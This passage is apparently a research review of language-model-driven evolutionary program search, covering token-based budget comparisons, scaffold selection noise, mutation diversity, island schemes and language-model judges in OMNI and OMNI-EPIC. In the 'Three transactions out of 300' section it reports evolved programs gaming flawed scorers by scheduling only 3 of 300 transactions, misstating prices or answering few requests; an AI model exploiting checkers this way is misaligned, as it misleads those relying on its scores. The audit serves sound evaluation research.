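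A starting program can narrow the search space too. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, worked on the problem of sums and differences of sets, where several methods got stuck at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. They noticed that the starting code looked only at whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may run into the millions. In a separate run they removed that code, mentioned the sparse solutions in the prompt, and reached 99%. (They also switched to another model and allowed more running time, so the hint can't take all the credit.)

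In these experiments, people limited what the searches could find. The searches could rewrite a candidate freely, but they could not give it more than three coefficients.

### Picking the luckiest scaffold

A *scaffold* is a program that answers a question by making a series of calls to a language model. Gideoni and colleagues compared ways of searching for scaffolds that solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. They ran every scaffold three times on the 2024 questions, then tested the best one from each search on the 2025 questions.

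Each search's chosen scaffold lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the two years. A hand-made scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and beat all of them on the 2025 questions. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that explains only part of the larger drop in the searches' scaffolds.

Most of the rest is luck. The team estimates that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 points. If a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds, it will pick the luckiest one, which will look about 5 points better than it is.

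When the team rescored the chosen scaffolds with ten repetitions, the one from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. The team recommends evaluating every scaffold in a short first round, then the most promising ones in a longer second round. With this two-round evaluation, independent sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as a vote over ten answers.

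### Why a proposal costs six times as much as a sample

Most papers in this field measure budgets in proposals rather than dollars. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined what this leaves out. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The team ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, logging 600 runs of 200 proposals each. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent samples per task. The main experiments used gpt-5-mini.

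The methods were OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. A proposal used about 23,000 tokens on average in OpenEvolve, 27,000 in EvoX and 34,000 in AdaEvolve. An independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000.

The gap exists because a request for a fresh program contains only the task description, while a request for a mutation also contains the parent and part of the archive, both of which get longer during the run. Retries and the extra calls that some methods make to guide the search raise the average to between 1.3 and 1.8 calls per proposal.

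An evolutionary run of 200 proposals at 23,000 tokens each uses 4.6 million tokens, enough for 920 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each. If the comparison matches the number of proposals instead of tokens, independent sampling gets only 200 samples.

How much the other 720 samples help depends on the task. If one fresh program in a thousand reaches some target score, the chance that at least one of m samples reaches it is 1 − 0.999^m, which is 18% for 200 samples and 60% for 920. But if reaching the target takes a long chain of improvements that no model writes in a single sample, the chance is close to zero for both sample sizes.

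The table shows evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, so 1 means a tie. The ranges cover the three methods, and the last column shows how much independent sampling gained from the final doubling of its samples. In PRISM, the task is to schedule work on servers that run language models. In Cloudcast, it is to plan how to send data to many places cheaply. In Heilbronn, it is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

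| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Equal proposals | Equal tokens | Gain from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

With the same number of tokens, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 23 to 28% on the three Heilbronn pairs of task and method. On the other 12 pairs, its advantage was 5% or less, and on one of these it did slightly worse.

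Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the budget is counted. Their own figures support a milder conclusion, that evolution's lead on most of these tasks was small to begin with. Counting tokens instead of proposals gave independent sampling about six times as many attempts, but lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Before the change, 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5%.

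Token counts are also an imperfect measure of budget, because providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and evolution's long prompts mostly add text to read. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, which set the budget in dollars, a ShinkaEvolve proposal was slightly cheaper than an independent sample, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve used cheaper models for some of the work. A search can also use fewer input tokens per program. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compared its system with separate calls that return one candidate each. With the same number of input tokens, TurboEvolve produced 800 programs and the separate calls produced about 169. TurboEvolve also reached a better score on an uncertainty inequality task, 0.330 against 0.353 (lower is better).

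### Three transactions out of 300

On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling. The table omits this result, which at first looked like evolution's greatest success.

The task consists of three workloads of 100 transactions each. A program must order each workload's transactions to finish as early as possible, and its score is 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper based on the same kind of runs, explains that the scorer checked whether the transactions in a program's answer were in a valid order, but not whether all 100 were there, so a list with a single transaction would pass.

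AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each of the three workloads and skipped the other 297. It had a total time of 46 and scored 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions, with a total time of 227 and a score of 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program also skipped transactions, but only about 45, all from one workload, and scored 4,973.

Selection made the problem worse, because a program with an inflated score is very likely to be chosen as a parent. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates got the inflated score.

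Oved and colleagues audited the task by rerunning programs from both sides and counting only those that scheduled every transaction. They excluded three runs in which all the top programs in the archive used the exploit. AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04. Counting tokens could not have revealed the problem, because the exploit turned up early, when little of the budget had been used, and the ratio was therefore 5.06 under both budgets.

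Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. Three runs, a common number in this field, would have had about a 15% chance of finding it. AdaEvolve's average score per run, 4,766, was also the highest of the three methods, but that average includes the two runs that found the trick. If those two runs had similar scores, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

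The audit found smaller problems elsewhere. Cloudcast's scorer calculated costs from prices that the program itself supplied, and removing one program that misstated its prices cut EvoX's advantage from 1.08 to 1.05. On PRISM, 22 of 120 runs had a top program that answered only about 2% of requests, though a separate check kept these out of the results. The scorers for circle packing and Heilbronn verify the whole answer, and the audit found no problems with them.

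### The case for evolution

The equal-token comparison ends when the 8,000 samples run out, after 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task. By then evolution had used about a fifth of its logged proposals and its scores were still rising, while independent sampling had almost stopped improving. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds. This is convincing for Heilbronn, where a good program can be improved many times, but less so for Cloudcast, where the last doubling of samples improved independent sampling's score by nearly as much as evolution's whole lead.

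A 5% margin also matters more on some tasks than on others. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, an improvement of less than 0.1%. The 4% by which EvoX and AdaEvolve beat independent sampling is more than 40 times as large, and is the difference between a decent packing and one that competes with the record.

The size of evolution's lead also depends on the model. Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and got similar results, with evolution ahead by 17 to 26% on Heilbronn and 1 to 7% on circle packing. But when they repeated the other three tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by 30% on average at equal tokens. On Cloudcast, where gpt-5-mini had shown almost no difference, the lead was 53 to 59%. The small margins in the table may therefore not hold for other models.

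Evolution did better in two more experiments, though neither equalised the cost of the two methods. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved control programs for mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. Prompting alone gained little after the first samples, while evolution kept improving. *CodeEvolve* beat a version of itself without evolution on all of its benchmarks. Both versions evaluated the same number of programs, but the one without evolution always worked from the same initial solution, as AlphaEvolve's did.

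*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) finds that evolution sometimes clearly outperforms independent sampling, but that the gains depend heavily on the task, the starting program, the evaluator and the model. This is consistent with the results above, and it means that a single benchmark, however carefully run, cannot settle whether evolution is worth using.

### One good parent or a whole archive

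Beck and colleagues use the name *Hill Sampling* for a very simple form of evolution that keeps one program, whereas independent sampling keeps none and systems such as OpenEvolve keep hundreds. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. Hill Sampling uses no archive or crossover.

With the same number of model calls, Hill Sampling did better than repeatedly editing the original program on circle packing and on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem. There was no significant difference on sums and differences of sets. Hill Sampling's best circle packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits, which ran in less than five hours on eight graphics processors. It beat the best previously published result, but only in the eighth decimal place.

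On the Erdős problem, they also tried adding features of larger systems to the method. They kept several top programs, mixed in random or deliberately different ones, ran separate populations, and showed the model the output of its code. None of these changes helped significantly, and most made the results worse. The study is limited because each comparison used three runs and each problem used a different model.

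Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. A *harness* is the set of rules for choosing which program the model edits next. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Their reference method also edits only the best program found so far.

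No harness was reliably better than this reference. The strongest used the best program 80% of the time and otherwise picked any earlier one at random. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023 before correction, but with 30 harnesses one is likely to look good by chance, and the corrected p-value was 0.678. The complete OpenEvolve-style set-ups, with MAP-Elites, several islands and extra programs in the prompt, ranked lowest. Some additions did help on particular problems. For example, both of the larger models did better on Heilbronn when the search sometimes returned to older programs.

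*Evolution or Illusion?* gives another reason to distrust rankings based on one run. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last of the three methods when each had a single run, but first when each had 40 runs and kept the best result. The best way to divide a budget also differed between methods. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

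Both *Evolution or Illusion?* and Gupta and colleagues find that the best method changes from task to task. Beck and colleagues instead recommend Hill Sampling as the default wherever a program can check the answers. Their study and the harness study agree that a large archive is rarely worth keeping on problems like these. Neither shows that evolution is useless, because editing the best program so far is itself evolution with a population of one. The harness study also doesn't include independent sampling. By contrast, *CodeEvolve*'s full system beat a plain evolutionary loop on every benchmark, and on one circle-packing problem the plain loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it.

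Using more of the budget on each candidate may work better than generating more candidates. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) gave two systems the same model and 40 million tokens each for circle packing. OpenEvolve, which generates each program in a single call, produced about 1,500 candidates and reached 2.541. Their own system, which lets the model run, test and repair its code before submitting it, produced about 450 candidates and reached 2.636. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each system had only two runs and the systems differed in many ways. Both also used evolution, so the experiment doesn't compare evolution with independent sampling.

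Since the best harness is hard to predict, Gupta and colleagues suggest identifying it during the search. The ranking of scores halfway through a run correlated strongly with the final ranking, above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations. They therefore simulated starting 12 runs with different harnesses and cutting them to five, then two, then one as the scores came in. This averaged 85.75% on their normalised scale, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the simple reference method on the same budget.

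## Mutation without selection: the operator studied on its own

Large archives did little to improve most of the searches in the equal-budget experiments. One possible reason is that the model keeps proposing the same few programs, whatever the archive holds. A full search can't easily confirm this, because selection also narrows a population. If a population fills with near copies of one program, that program may have outscored its rivals, or the model may write much the same program whichever parent it gets.

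In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky remove selection to separate its effects from those of the mutation operator. A language model repeatedly mutates a program, and each valid result becomes the next parent, however bad it is. The loop uses no score, so if a chain keeps returning to the same programs, the operator is the cause.

### Programs and skeletons

The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a tiny language. `IF` and `WHILE` work as usual, and `PROGN` runs two statements in order. Four sensor tests, such as `IS_WALL`, can each check forward, left or right, and `AND`, `OR` and `NOT` combine them. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing.

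The team also reduces each program to a *skeleton* to distinguish changes in structure from changes in detail. The skeleton keeps the control flow but replaces every action with `ACTION`, every sensor test with `PRED`, every direction with `DIR` and every logical operator with `BOOL`. For example, the program `IF(IS_WALL(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` has the skeleton `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`.

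Here is a made-up chain of four mutations from that program:

| Step | Program | New program? | New skeleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `IF(IS_WALL(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | – | – |
| 1 | `IF(IS_WALL(RIGHT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | yes | no |
| 2 | `IF(IS_WALL(RIGHT), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | yes | no |
| 3 | `IF(IS_WALL(RIGHT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | no | no |
| 4 | `IF(IS_WALL(RIGHT), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | no | no |

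The first mutation only changes `LEFT` to `RIGHT`. From step 1 on, the chain alternates between two programs. The skeleton never changes. Because 180 valid programs share it, even a chain that didn't repeat programs could keep the same skeleton for many steps. Changing the skeleton requires changing the control flow, such as by replacing `MOVE_FORWARD` with `WHILE(IS_EMPTY(FORWARD), MOVE_FORWARD)`.

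### 150 chains and a control

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. ChatGPT wrote 50 paraphrases of the instruction "Produce a mutated program", and the team ran each one from three starting programs, the smallest of which was the single command `MOVE_FORWARD`. This gave 150 chains of 300 accepted mutations each. As a control, the team ran another 150 chains from the same starting programs with the classical operator, random subtree mutation. They capped program depth in the control so that the operator couldn't keep finding new programs just by making them larger.

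The control visited about 270 different programs and 143 different skeletons per chain, so the language allows plenty of variety. The model's chains visited a median of about 10 skeletons. In 87% of those chains the count stayed below 20, so over 93% of their mutations produced a structure the chain had already visited. Most chains found nearly all their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps.

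Gurkan and colleagues say that the size of the starting program made only a modest difference, which is true of the number of skeletons visited but not the number of programs. In their full results, 91 of the 100 chains from the small and medium programs visited fewer than 100 programs, compared with 15 of the 50 chains from the large one. A large program has more directions and actions to swap, so a chain can keep producing new text while its structure stays the same. With one of the wordings, the chain from the large program visited 241 programs and 7 skeletons.

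Short cycles dominated. In one typical chain, the programs varied for a while, and then the chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two of them, as in the table above. This happens because each call receives only the current program and a fixed instruction. If the model usually answers program A with B, and B with A, the chain will alternate until chance breaks the pattern. If the model does this 98% of the time, that takes 50 steps on average. The real chains behaved roughly like this, staying with a few programs for dozens of steps, jumping abruptly to something quite different, and getting stuck again.

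### Wording and choice of model

The team then ran four of the 50 wordings 30 times each from the medium starting program. The table shows the average number of different programs and skeletons per chain, with the control for comparison.

| Instruction | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
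| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical operator (all three starting programs) | about 270 | about 143 |

So one sentence in the prompt brings the model level with the control. Convergence therefore looks more like a strong default of mutation by a language model, although the paper's abstract suggests it is intrinsic.

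Gurkan and colleagues also describe the effect of wording as hard to predict. For example, five prompts that asked for small changes each produced 4 programs from the smallest starting program, while "minor but meaningful" produced 41. But the most productive wordings follow a fairly clear pattern. Only five of the 50 wordings reached 20 skeletons from all three starting programs. Four of these are the only ones of the 50 that use "creative", "creatively" or "exploratory", and the fifth asks for "structural changes".

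Of the 50 wordings, 19 specify a change that is small, slight, minor, subtle or incremental, so part of the main result comes from the model following instructions. I doubt that this explains most of it, because neutral wordings converged as well.

The instruction "Produce a modified program that differs from the original", for instance, led to 5, 2 and 6 skeletons from the three starting programs. Small changes mostly didn't add up to a new structure over the 300 steps, although they can.

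The choice of model mattered at least as much. The team tried seven models or settings with the same four wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs and a single skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, well above the control. Models that explored under one wording tended to explore under the others, and the two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it.

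These comparisons are weak evidence because they use only one chain for each combination of model and wording. In the 50-wording experiment, the single chain with the "exploratory" wording and the medium starting program reached 162 programs, whereas the same combination averaged 269 over 30 chains. Newer models have since replaced all seven, and the problem may be milder in current systems if reasoning is what helps.

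### Structure without behaviour

Nobody ran the programs in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the variety was useful. Many of the control's 143 skeletons could be worthless. Changing one `LEFT` to `RIGHT` can send the agent into a wall, while a program with a new skeleton may behave exactly as the old one did.

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a search for formulas that fit data, in which a language model normally mutates the candidates. Replacing the model with classical subtree mutation made the formulas less accurate, averaged over five runs on two problems. The classical operator may well have produced more variety, but variety alone didn't make it the better operator.

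The tiny language is another limit, since models are trained on far more Python than grid commands. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) offers some evidence of the same behaviour elsewhere. It had a model repeatedly fix bugs in the same code. Some chains settled on one version, and others cycled, in some cases between a correct version and a broken one. The experiment used a temperature of 0, at which the model gives the same answer to the same input, so once a version repeats, the chain must loop. The paper suggests that the model has often learned only one of the many correct ways to write a piece of code, and drifts toward it.

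### Mode collapse in full searches

Unlike in these chains, the prompt in a full search usually includes scores and several earlier programs. This could help the model avoid repeating itself, but Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACEvolve* that it often makes things worse.

Their test problem was to recover the equation of an oscillating system from data. In the simplest version of their search, each prompt included a summary of everything tried so far. Most runs got stuck, and a run that didn't find a good equation early was unlikely to find one later. Yan and colleagues call this mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs, or of a whole population, to a few similar forms. They think the failed attempts in the prompt lead the model to propose more of the same. This is plausible, but the evidence they show is mainly stalled scores, which could have other causes.

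Li and colleagues saw the narrowing directly in several early runs of MadEvolve, their cosmology system, when all the islands converged to nearly identical programs. Islands are meant to prevent this, but by default MadEvolve copies the best tenth of each island to its neighbour every five generations. With five islands in a ring, a successful program can reach all of them in about 20 generations. The team changed how often the islands exchanged programs and how many they exchanged, along with the settings for choosing models and types of edit, but didn't measure what each change contributed. They report that trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were enough to spot the problem.

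Since both systems also select for high scores, neither case shows how much of the narrowing came from the operator.

### Islands and backtracking

Yan and colleagues did measure their remedies. The first, *backtracking*, watches for a stalled search. If the best error so far falls from s₀ to s₁ and the target is r, the relative progress is

R = (s₀ − s₁) / (s₀ − r)

If the target is 0, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and a fall from 0.008 to 0.006 both give R = 0.25. A step without improvement gives R = 0. When a running average of R drops below a threshold, the search returns to an earlier state, usually from well back in the run, and deletes everything after that state from the prompt.

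In ten runs per version, adding backtracking to a system that already pruned its history got rid of the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse. The team then added a second island, so that a stalled island could either backtrack or borrow from the other. The average error was lower than in the complete one-island system by a factor of about 1.7. The error at the 75th percentile of runs, counting from the worst, fell by a factor of about 20, while the best and worst runs barely changed.

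Other results seem to conflict on whether mixing islands helps. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), merging all islands into one pool hurt performance more than any other change tested. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), results improved steadily as the chance of drawing parents from different islands rose from 0 to 0.5, the highest value tried.

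These can both be right because there are two kinds of mixing. Copying the best programs between islands makes the islands more alike. Putting parents from different islands into one prompt gives the model dissimilar programs to combine, and the islands can stay distinct. *LEVI* (2026) builds on the second idea. It sends about 90% of its calls to a small model for single edits, and shows a larger model good programs from widely separated parts of the archive.

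### Asking for a mutation of a given size

Classical mutation operators have a setting for how much to change. In *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models for the Efficient Evolution*, Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models a similar setting by asking them to change a stated percentage of the code, from 2% to 40%. GPT-4o roughly complied, especially when the prompt also gave the equivalent number of lines. GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes regardless of the percentage requested.

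Yin and colleagues then drew the size of each mutation at random, with the probability of changing α lines proportional to α^(−1.5). A one-line change is about 2.8 times as likely as a two-line change and 32 times as likely as a ten-line change, so the search makes mostly small edits and occasionally large ones. With GPT-4o and a hand-written prompt, the search improved faster than the original system, averaged over five runs. With a prompt written by ChatGPT, it did no better than the original. They didn't measure diversity, so the faster progress may not have come from escaping repetition.

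### Four models instead of one

If every model has its own habits, several models should get stuck in different places. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Four searches ran side by side, each with its own MAP-Elites archive, and passed their best programs to one another. In one set-up all four used the same model, and in the other each used a different one. A single search with the same total number of model calls served as the baseline. At the end, the team merged the four archives:

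| Set-up | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among four different models broadened the archive, but using four copies of one model did not. A program that a search received from a different model filled an empty cell 42 to 48% of the time, compared with 9 to 35% for a program from another copy of the same model.

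The coverage result is the most reliable. A caption in the paper gives the highest QD score to the four copies of one model, which contradicts the table. The evolved programs also did somewhat better against human-written opponents when the models differed, but there were few runs, and the differences in performance were often within the variation between runs. Donaghy and Rastogi tested only Core War.

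### Evolving the numbers behind the prompt

Since wording has such a large and erratic effect, one could let evolution choose it. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) instead evolves *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the tokens of its prompt. Its system, QD-LLM, puts eight extra embeddings in front of the task and evolves only those, about 32,000 numbers in all, while the model stays fixed. The extra embeddings needn't correspond to any real words.

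Mutation adds random noise to the embeddings, and crossover takes a weighted average of two parents' embeddings. A third operator shifts the embeddings slightly in eight random directions, measures how the traits of the output change, and then moves toward a region of the archive with few candidates.

On a set of 164 Python problems, QD-LLM reached an average coverage of 0.41 over 30 runs. QDAIF, an earlier quality-diversity method that uses a language model both to write and to judge, reached 0.28. Ordinary sampling reached 0.19 and plain MAP-Elites 0.18, so an archive alone did not widen the range of programs the model wrote.

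Evolving the embeddings accounts for less than half of the lead over QDAIF. When Guo and colleagues switched it off and kept the rest of the system, coverage fell only to 0.35 and the QD score dropped by 16%.

The reported numbers of model calls are also inconsistent. Each aimed mutation reportedly needs nine extra calls, and QD-LLM uses one for 35% of its proposals. That comes to about 1,575 extra calls over 500 proposals, yet the paper's cost comparison lists 590 calls in total for QD-LLM and 620 for QDAIF. If the extra calls were made, QD-LLM used more than three times as many calls as QDAIF, the method it beat.

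## Experiments with a model as judge inside the search

Nearly all the searches described so far used a scorer to decide what to keep. Nobody knows how to write a scorer for good stories or for tasks worth learning, so some systems use a language model as a judge instead. Researchers usually test the judge with an ablation, running the same search with and without it and comparing the results.

An ablation can show that the judge improves whatever the experimenters chose to measure. An improvement measured by a simulator is evidence of an effect outside the judge, but one measured by a language model may only mean that this model and the judge, which may be the same model, give similar ratings.

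### Learning progress

Zhang and colleagues built OMNI to choose training tasks for an agent, a neural network that learns to play a game by trial and error. In the main experiments, the candidates are a fixed list of tasks, such as collecting wood, and OMNI only decides which one the agent practises next.

An agent gains little from practising a task it has mastered or one far beyond its ability. OMNI therefore looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and keeps two running averages of the results. The fast average moves a tenth of the way toward each new result, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way toward the fast one. The gap between them is the task's *learning progress*.

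If the agent's success rate on a task jumps from 0 to 60% and stays there, after 10 tests the fast average is 39% and the slow one is 18%, a gap of 21 points. After 50 tests the averages are 60% and 58%, so the task gets little extra practice. Only the size of the gap matters, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

OMNI makes two corrections before it takes the gap. It first adjusts for luck. If random actions succeed at a rate r, a measured rate s becomes (s − r)/(1 − r). It then stretches the low end of the scale by replacing each average p with

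f(p) = 0.9p / [p + 0.1(1 − 2p)]

With this formula, a rise from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. The extra weight makes early progress easier to notice on hard tasks, where the agent rarely succeeds.

### The judge's verdict

Learning progress can't distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation on an old one. An agent that can collect one piece of wood will also make progress on collecting two, then three, and so on.

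OMNI takes the task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting. It then asks the judge, a language model, which of the other tasks are boring for an agent that can already do this one, and labels those boring. It repeats the procedure with the most successful unlabeled task until every task has a label. Finally, it multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

For example, suppose an agent can already collect wood, and its learning progress is the same on "collect coal" and "collect 2 wood". Without a judge, each task would get half of the practice. If the judge labels "collect 2 wood" as boring, the weights become 0.5 for coal and 0.0005 for wood. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.5005, gives coal about 99.9% of the practice and wood about 0.1%.

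With this penalty, 90 boring tasks would together get less than a tenth of the practice given to one interesting task with the same learning progress. A task that the judge wrongly marks as boring therefore gets almost no practice, at least until OMNI next updates its labels.

### Fifteen tasks worth learning

The main test used GPT-3 as the judge and took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, many of which require earlier tools. Zhang and colleagues counted 15 of the game's 22 tasks as interesting, leaving out the survival tasks. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 extremely hard tasks on which they set the agent's success to zero.

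Each method ran ten times for 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

| How the system picks tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
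| Learning progress and judge | 14 | 82 | 78% |

Picking at random is a weak baseline, because about 91% of the practice goes to tasks the agent can't do. Comparing learning progress with and without the judge is more informative, and the difference is large. The measurement is also independent of the judge, since the game determines whether the agent has made an iron pickaxe.

The agent learned more of the boring tasks with the judge than without it, roughly 68 compared with 46, although it rarely practised them. Presumably an agent that has learned to find iron can collect it twice without much further training.

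The results were similar in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made of simple instructions such as picking up an object. The agent learned 8 tasks with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 4 using learning progress alone.

The weak point of the Crafter test is its definition of "interesting". The researchers chose the 15 interesting tasks themselves and generated the boring ones by a single rule. Their prompt reveals this rule to the model, because the first of its three worked examples labels "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring for an agent that can already collect wood.

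They also compared the judge with an *oracle*, a hand-made rule that treats exactly their 15 tasks as interesting. The two did about equally well, which the team takes as evidence that language models capture much of what people find interesting. The result is better evidence that GPT-3 could continue a pattern it had just seen, because the judgments it matched were those of the people who wrote its prompt.

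### Compound tasks and synonyms

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a simpler tool, *sentence embeddings*, could replace the judge. An embedding represents a sentence as a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. The team grouped the tasks by the embeddings of their descriptions and treated a task as boring if its group already contained an interesting one. This worked as well as GPT-3 on the Crafter tasks above, so recognising numerical repeats evidently doesn't require a language model that can reason about the tasks.

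The judge did have an advantage once the team added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". A compound task's description is longer and looks unlike that of either part, so the embeddings overestimate its novelty. A language model can infer that an agent able to do both parts has little left to learn. In these shorter runs, the agent learned 96 tasks with the judge, 67 with learning progress alone, and 101 with the oracle.

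A third version added synonyms, so that the list included "gather wood" as well as "collect wood". The agent had no knowledge of English. It received each task as a bare set of words and had to learn from experience that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing. GPT-3 labeled the synonyms boring, as most people probably would, which kept the agent from getting that experience. The agent learned 307 tasks with GPT-3 as judge, 302 without a judge, and 389 with an oracle that treated synonyms as interesting.

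The researchers then added to the prompt that the agent sees synonymous tasks as completely different, and the number rose to 393. The fix was easy once they knew the problem, but they found the problem by comparing the judge with an oracle, which they acknowledge people can't always build in more complex domains. The case also shows that a judge's choices can match human taste and still guide a search poorly, because what interests a person may not be what the learner needs.

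### When a model also writes the tasks

Because the task list in Crafter is fixed, no part of the system can reword a task to make it sound more interesting to the judge. A system in which a model also invents the tasks lacks this safeguard.

Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 which tasks an agent in a simulated kitchen could and couldn't do. GPT-4 then proposed new tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when tasks were selected by learning progress alone and none when they were selected at random.

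This comparison is much less even than the one in Crafter. The two baselines drew their tasks from random combinations of object states, such as a single task that combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up a loaf. The team also tested each method only on tasks which that method had sampled, so a method could do well by proposing easier tasks. That ability is useful in a training system, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 can recognise an interesting task.

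Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let the model write the whole environment. The system works in a loop:

1. It picks a random task from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks that earlier agents failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
3. Another call to a model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator, including the rewards and a test for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
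4. A judge compares the finished task with the most similar tasks in the archive. If it finds the new task uninteresting, the system discards it.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task. The archive stores the task whether the robot succeeds or not, although the model first gets some chances to modify a task that the robot has failed.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too, starting from what it had learned on the moving bridge.

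Each task gets a second look in step 4 because the model that proposes it sees only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new. They also expect a model to be better at recognising a good task than at inventing one.

### Ablations of OMNI-EPIC

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had no archive. In the other, they removed the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skipped the judge's check for interestingness.

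The full system did significantly better than both reduced versions on two measures. For the first, coverage, the researchers embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. They skipped the training for this test and assumed that the robot learned every task. The second measure, taken from runs with real training, was the number of new tasks that the robot learned and that a language model judged interesting compared with those already solved.

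The second measure is close to circular. The full system prompts a model for interesting tasks and discards those that a model rates as dull, and the measure then counts how many of the remaining tasks a model rates as interesting. Removing the judge would lower this count even if people saw no difference between the tasks produced with and without it.

Coverage doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on a judgment of what is interesting. But it counts every kind of difference, including trivial ones. The team also ran each version only three times. With so few runs, the exact form of the rank test they used can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other. The size of the difference is therefore more convincing than its reported significance.

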